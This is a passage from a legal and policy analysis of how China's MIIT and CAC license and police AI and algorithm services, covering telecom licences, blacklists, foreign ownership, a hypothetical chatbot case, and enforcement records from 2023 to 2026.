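MIIT also publishes two blacklists. A licence holder that receives any administrative penalty from a telecommunications authority is put on a list of companies with a poor record and stays there for at least a year. If its licence is revoked, the company and its main managers go straight onto a more serious "dishonesty" list for at least three years. A company can't obtain a new licence while it, its main investors or its main managers are on the dishonesty list. Operators and hosting companies must treat both lists as an important factor when deciding whom to do business with,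 so a penalised company may struggle to find a host even while it still has a licence.

These licensing controls apply to services that use networks and servers in mainland China. A foreign website with no mainland host has no access contract for MIIT to end.

### The link to algorithm filing

Under Article 33 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, a provider loses its algorithm filing if it loses its telecom licence or general business licence for a grave violation, or if it ends its service without going through the cancellation procedure. The article would not apply if the telecom licence merely expired, unless the provider also stopped its service.

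No article provides for the reverse, so if CAC cancels a filing because the provider submitted false information, the provider keeps its telecom licence. CAC could still affect the licence indirectly, because the licensing measures require MIIT to cancel a licence when another agency's penalty makes the licensed business impossible. But a penalty that stopped one algorithm would rarely shut down a company's whole business.

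Licensing also gives MIIT less control over technical supporters. The Measures define an internet information service as one that supplies information to internet users, so a company that only sells a model to other businesses may not need this telecom licence, even though the Deep Synthesis Provisions cover it. MIIT would then have to act through the company's customers or its hosting provider.

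### Foreign ownership

Foreign investors can generally own no more than 50% of a value-added telecom business, with exceptions for some services such as e-commerce. Article 17 of the Measures also requires MIIT's consent before a commercial provider enters a joint venture with a foreign company or lists its shares, at home or abroad. MIIT itself decides on licences for foreign-invested companies, even if they plan to operate in only one province.

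Since 2024 the government has relaxed the limits in selected places and services. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, reports that on 23 October 2024 MIIT launched a pilot in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen that allows wholly foreign-owned companies to run data centres and provide online data and transaction processing. A month later, according to Bird & Bird, Shanghai began accepting applications from foreign companies in Lin-gang, part of its free trade zone, and other areas. Under MIIT's notice, the pilot also covers some information services, but not news, publishing, audiovisual or cultural services. A foreign company could therefore host someone else's chatbot more easily than offer its own.

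In April 2025 the Ministry of Commerce announced a plan to relax foreign ownership limits further. According to Bird & Bird, the plan would remove the limits on app stores and on services that connect users to the internet, and would let foreign investors take stakes of up to 50% in domestic virtual private networks. App stores have to check the filings of deep synthesis apps. A foreign-owned store with its own licence would answer directly to MIIT, so looser ownership rules could extend the ministry's reach over the companies that distribute AI products.

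### From launch to loss of licence: a chatbot company

Suppose a domestically owned company in Hangzhou trains its own language model and sells subscriptions to a chatbot app throughout China. It needs the following approvals and filings.

| Requirement | Authority | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom licence | MIIT, because the service covers several provinces | Confiscation of gains and a fine of three to five times their value, or of 100,000 to 1 million yuan if gains are small; closure in grave cases; hosting companies must refuse access |
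| App filing | Zhejiang communications administration | Hosting companies and app stores must refuse the app |
| Algorithm filing | CAC | A warning, then suspended updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; app stores may refuse the app |
| Security assessment | CAC and the police | Penalties under other laws |
| Generative AI filing | CAC, through its Zhejiang office | The company may not launch the service to the public |
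| News permit, if the app provides news | CAC | Penalties under other laws; the company also lacks a document it needs for the telecom licence |

CAC is involved in more of these steps, but the telecom licence carries the heaviest fixed penalties, and the company can't lawfully obtain hosting without it. The sector permits can also delay the licence, because Article 5 of the Measures requires companies in fields such as news, publishing, education and healthcare to get the relevant department's consent before they apply.

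If the chatbot regularly writes material inciting ethnic hatred, users spread it widely, and the company ignores complaints, the company has broken its duty to stop the material, keep records and report it. CAC's Zhejiang office would probably act first. Under Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, it could order the company to suspend new registrations or the chatbot itself. Bird & Bird report a similar order from December 2024, when CAC's Nanchang office ordered a generative AI company to shut down the services concerned and correct its content review after its system produced illegal content. CAC can issue such orders without any action from MIIT.

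The police can punish the company or, if the conduct is criminal, begin a prosecution, but only the authority that issued the licence can use the powers in Articles 20 and 23 of the Measures, which include revoking it. Because this company operates nationwide, that authority is MIIT in Beijing, not the Zhejiang administration. MIIT would presumably rely on what CAC or the police found about the content. It could first order the company to suspend business and make corrections, then revoke the licence if the case was serious enough. The company could request a hearing before the revocation and afterwards apply for administrative review or sue.

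If the revocation stood, MIIT would announce it, inform the company registry and put the company and its main managers on the dishonesty list. It would also notify operators and hosting companies, which could no longer connect the service. Under Article 33, CAC would then have to cancel the company's algorithm filing. The company would still own its model and might be able to supply it to another licensed provider as a technical supporter, but would probably need a new algorithm filing to do so.

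## How the rules have been enforced

On 1 August 2023 Apple removed from its China store more than 100 apps that offered services like ChatGPT. According to Shen's South China Morning Post report, *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, they included ChatGAi Plus, then ninth on the store's paid app chart, and Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese voice recognition company iFlytek. Han Kun's 2023 article probably describes the same removal but dates it to July.

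The developer of OpenCat, an app that relied on ChatGPT, posted Apple's notice online. Apple told developers that their apps included illegal content and that the government had been tightening regulation of deep synthesis and generative AI. Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store* quotes Apple as writing that deep synthesis technologies "must fulfill permitting requirements to operate in China", including a licence from MIIT. Apple added that OpenCat was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the necessary permits.

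### The licence in Apple's notice

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require app stores to check security assessments and CAC filings. Apple instead asked developers for an MIIT licence, which the provisions do not create.

Of MIIT's licences and filings, the telecom licence is the one Apple most likely meant. ChatGAi Plus charged its users, so it almost certainly needed one. The ICP filing, which is also on MIIT's 2022 list, is less likely because it is for free services. MIIT's new filing for apps is even less likely because it did not begin until September. Apple may also have confused CAC's algorithm filing with an MIIT licence.

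The telecom licence does not fully match Apple's complaint to OpenCat either. Apple said ChatGPT lacked permits, but the licence belongs to the company that runs a service. Limits on foreign ownership would also have made it very hard for OpenAI to obtain one in its own name. If Apple meant that the underlying model needed a licence, OpenCat's developer could not have solved the problem by getting one.

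Spark's removal is harder to explain this way. iFlytek is a Chinese company and had built its own model. It told investors that it had updated the app, and Spark was back the next morning, 12 hours after its removal according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. A decision on a telecom licence can take 60 days, so iFlytek is very unlikely to have obtained one overnight. It may have shown Apple a licence it already had, or the problem may have been something else.

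Apple may instead have been preparing for the generative AI measures, which took effect two weeks later. Its notice mentioned generative AI, but the measures were not yet law on 1 August. Baidu's ERNIE Bot also stayed in the store, possibly because only people with invitation codes could use it, though no one involved has said so.

TechNode also cites the Chinese outlet China Star Market, whose anonymous source was close to the regulators. According to that source, the apps' collection and use of data did not meet the required standard, and most would take a long time to return. This would explain Spark's quick return better than a missing licence does, if the problem was a data fault that iFlytek could fix in an update. But the explanation rests on one source, and it does not explain what Apple wrote about ChatGPT's permits.

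Apple probably removed the apps for more than one reason. Missing permits best explain the removal of apps that relied on ChatGPT, while a fault in the app itself best explains the removal of Spark. TechNode reports that Apple attributed the removals to government orders, but no account identifies the agency that gave them. The removals are therefore good evidence that Apple required MIIT licensing for AI apps, but poor evidence that MIIT was enforcing the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

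### What MIIT does itself

In August 2025 MIIT published a revised list of the matters on which it can take administrative action. According to LexisNexis' *MIIT Issues 2025 List of the Administrative Law Enforcement Items* (2025), the list has 268 items, each with its subject, category of action and legal basis. For example, approval of national information network projects is a licensing item based on Article 44 of the Telecommunications Regulations.

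According to MLex's *China's enforcement list for industrial, tech sectors highlights AI, cybersecurity* (2025), MIIT's enforcement list includes checks on whether providers of recommendation algorithms and generative AI meet their core safety obligations, and possible enforcement against deep synthesis and generative AI companies that fall short of required safety standards. This is the clearest sign that MIIT regards the two rules as part of its own work. But the list sets out powers that MIIT already has under other legislation, and it does not record how often MIIT has used them. CAC had published its own list a little earlier, which the July issue of Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) describes as CAC's first list of inspection items for companies, with personal information as a main focus.

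MIIT has also used persuasion. On 17 May 2025, under its guidance, two industry associations and a group of telecom and internet companies published ten service pledges for the year, according to a ministry announcement carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Most of the pledges concern everyday complaints, such as automatic renewals, hidden tariffs and recycled phone numbers that are still tied to a previous owner's accounts. In the seventh, companies promised to publish the basic principles, purposes and mechanisms of the algorithms in their apps, and to give users a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations.

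This is almost word for word what Articles 16 and 17 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions had required for more than three years. It is a bit strange for companies to promise, as a service to the public, to obey a rule that already binds them. MIIT may have thought that compliance was poor, or wanted to make an existing right better known. Either way, it treated the matter as customer service. In the announcement, MIIT attached no penalty to the pledge and said only that it would guide companies in working out the details.

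MIIT is much more forceful with apps that mistreat users in other ways. In the third quarter of 2025, it ordered corrections to 1,970 apps and had 76 removed from stores, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. In its notice for that quarter, it named the Sogou browser and the ride-hailing app Dida for not offering human customer service. In November 2025, MIIT and other departments listed 39 apps and software components that collected or used personal information unlawfully. Another 24 followed in March 2026, including the recruitment app Yupao Zhipin, which MIIT accused of misleading users into giving personal information. The company's founder said it had withdrawn the function.

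The communications administrations issue similar notices, and the August 2025 issue of Bird & Bird's update covers some from Shanghai and Jiangsu. None of the notices described here is against an app for forcing personalised content on its users, which would come closest to enforcing Article 17. Even such a notice might not mention the algorithm rule, because the personal information law gives users a similar right to refuse personalised content.

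These notices do show that MIIT prefers to name the app, set a deadline and, if the company does nothing, have the app removed from the stores. The company keeps its telecom licence throughout. In March 2026, MIIT took an even lighter approach to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, by publishing security advice for people using it at work and at home.

### Cases from CAC and the police

The cases that cite the Deep Synthesis Provisions come from CAC. On 16 September 2025 it published ten typical cases on network security, personal information and AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) highlights one against a Zhejiang technology company over the security assessment that deep synthesis services must undergo.

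CAC published a similar set a year later, and Xinhua's report of 15 September 2026 gives more detail. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. The company did not visibly label the output, left the required information out of the files' metadata and had not carried out a security assessment. CAC found breaches of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the labelling measures and its separate regulation on security assessments, and ordered the mini-program offline. It imposed no fine, which is consistent with the Provisions, as they don't include fines.

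The company lost its whole service even though no regulator acted against a telecom licence. For a small provider that reaches users through someone else's platform, an order to go offline has much the same effect as revoking a licence, and CAC can issue that order without MIIT.

The other AI case in that set had a milder outcome. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models made by others, also without a security assessment. Under the generative AI measures, CAC's local office gave the company a warning and ordered it to make corrections. The remaining eight cases involved hacked websites, leaked data and unlawful collection of personal information.

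Local offices have mostly used the newer generative AI measures too. Bird & Bird report that in November 2025 CAC's Shanghai office had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI unlawfully. It also penalised three websites that had refused to make corrections, the first time it had applied the measures in this way, and gave five first-time offenders guidance instead of a penalty. In December an AI platform in Chongqing received a warning after its chat function produced prohibited material. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI measures, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). A chatbot is usually a deep synthesis service as well, so CAC can often choose which rule to cite. Counting only cases under the Deep Synthesis Provisions would therefore understate how much CAC polices deep synthesis.

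CAC's largest effort so far is a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. It covers large models without the required filing, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July, according to CAC's notice on the first phase, the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and 26,000 accounts. "Dealt with" could mean anything from an order to correct a fault to removal. The notice credits CAC's offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Guangdong, and describes extra checks by companies such as Huawei. It does not mention MIIT, but the Guangdong office set up a mechanism with other local departments, which may include the communications administration. A second phase, which People's Daily Online reported in September, turned to false information, impersonation and harm to minors.

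The police signed both rules but play a small part in these cases. In the September 2026 set, CAC referred one suspect to them, an employee who had planted a malicious program in an app before leaving the company, which was unrelated to either rule. In Shanghai, police and prosecutors worked with CAC's offices during 2025 on cases that included AI-generated rumours about businesses. The rumour cases are closer to the subject of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but they targeted the people who made the false content, and most of the Provisions' duties fall on the companies that supply the tools.

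### Joint campaigns

In November 2024 CAC began a campaign against abuses of platform algorithms together with MIIT and the other two signatories of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. The campaign covered many of the same subjects as the Provisions, including manipulated rankings, price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers. MIIT's name on the campaign shows that it supported the effort, but is little evidence of what its officials did. According to Bird & Bird's update for November and December 2024, CAC and its local offices carried out the practical measures against generative AI companies in those months, such as filings, registrations and penalties.

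MIIT does take the lead when the industry is one it oversees. On 10 September 2025 it began a campaign with CAC, the police and three other bodies against online abuses in the car industry. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and 5 other authorities launched joint* (2025) connects the campaign with generative AI and false advertising, and Bird & Bird lists its targets as illegal profiteering, false promotion and malicious defamation. MIIT promotes car manufacturing, and carmakers were among the victims of these abuses. Algorithms were incidental to its aim of protecting the industry from harmful content.

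CAC's leadership seems to think that agencies could cooperate better. In December 2026 Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC director who signed both rules, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* that regulation had expanded from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents. He added that some of the most prominent problems involve several departments, and called for mechanisms to share information, handle cases together and enforce the law jointly. A joint rule from 2021 evidently did not settle how the agencies would work together day to day. The July 2026 draft of the Measures on Internet Information Services would keep the work divided, with enforcement on content going to CAC and market entry to the telecommunications authority, according to Xinhua's text of the draft.

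### Closures and revoked licences

CAC's annual totals are the main public evidence that regulators use telecom licensing against websites. According to DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025), CAC and MIIT together revoked the licences of 10,946 websites or shut them down in 2024. CAC also summoned 11,159 websites and platforms for talks, warned or fined 4,046 and took down 200 apps.

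These totals cover online violations of every kind. Xinhua's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025) mentions harm to minors, online violence and disinformation, while DLA Piper emphasises personal data and cybersecurity. Fake websites are another large group. CAC dealt with 1,418 in 2025, and The Star's *China removes 759 fake websites in scam crackdown* (2026) reports 759 more in the first half of 2026, most posing as companies or public institutions. A scam site that copies a bank's home page has little to do with recommendation algorithms and often has no licence. The joint figure also combines revocations with closures, so it does not show how many companies lost a licence.

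Most other measures fell in 2025. CAC's offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, about half as many as the year before, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) and China Daily (2026). CAC's work on labels and unfiled services grew in the same year, so the fall does not mean that enforcement on AI eased.

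There appear to be no publicly documented cases of MIIT revoking a telecom licence for breach of either rule. Some may still have occurred. CAC publishes only selected cases and usually hides the company's name, so outsiders can't match them with later licence decisions. A communications administration's decision against a small local website would also attract little attention.

A search for licence revocations under the recommendation algorithm or deep synthesis rules could also miss relevant cases, because MIIT's power to revoke comes from the Measures on Internet Information Services. If a company lost its licence because its recommendation feed kept spreading forbidden content, the decision would probably cite the Measures and not the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions.

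The threat of losing a licence can also make companies comply even if MIIT revokes no licences. A company that expects to renew its licence with MIIT has good reason to correct a fault after the first warning, which leaves almost no public record. However, the record would look the same if MIIT never made the threat, so the lack of cases can't show that the threat works.

A revocation against a large provider would be much harder to miss, because MIIT would have to announce it and millions of users would lose the service. So MIIT has very probably never used this power against a major platform over its algorithms, though it may have used it against smaller ones.
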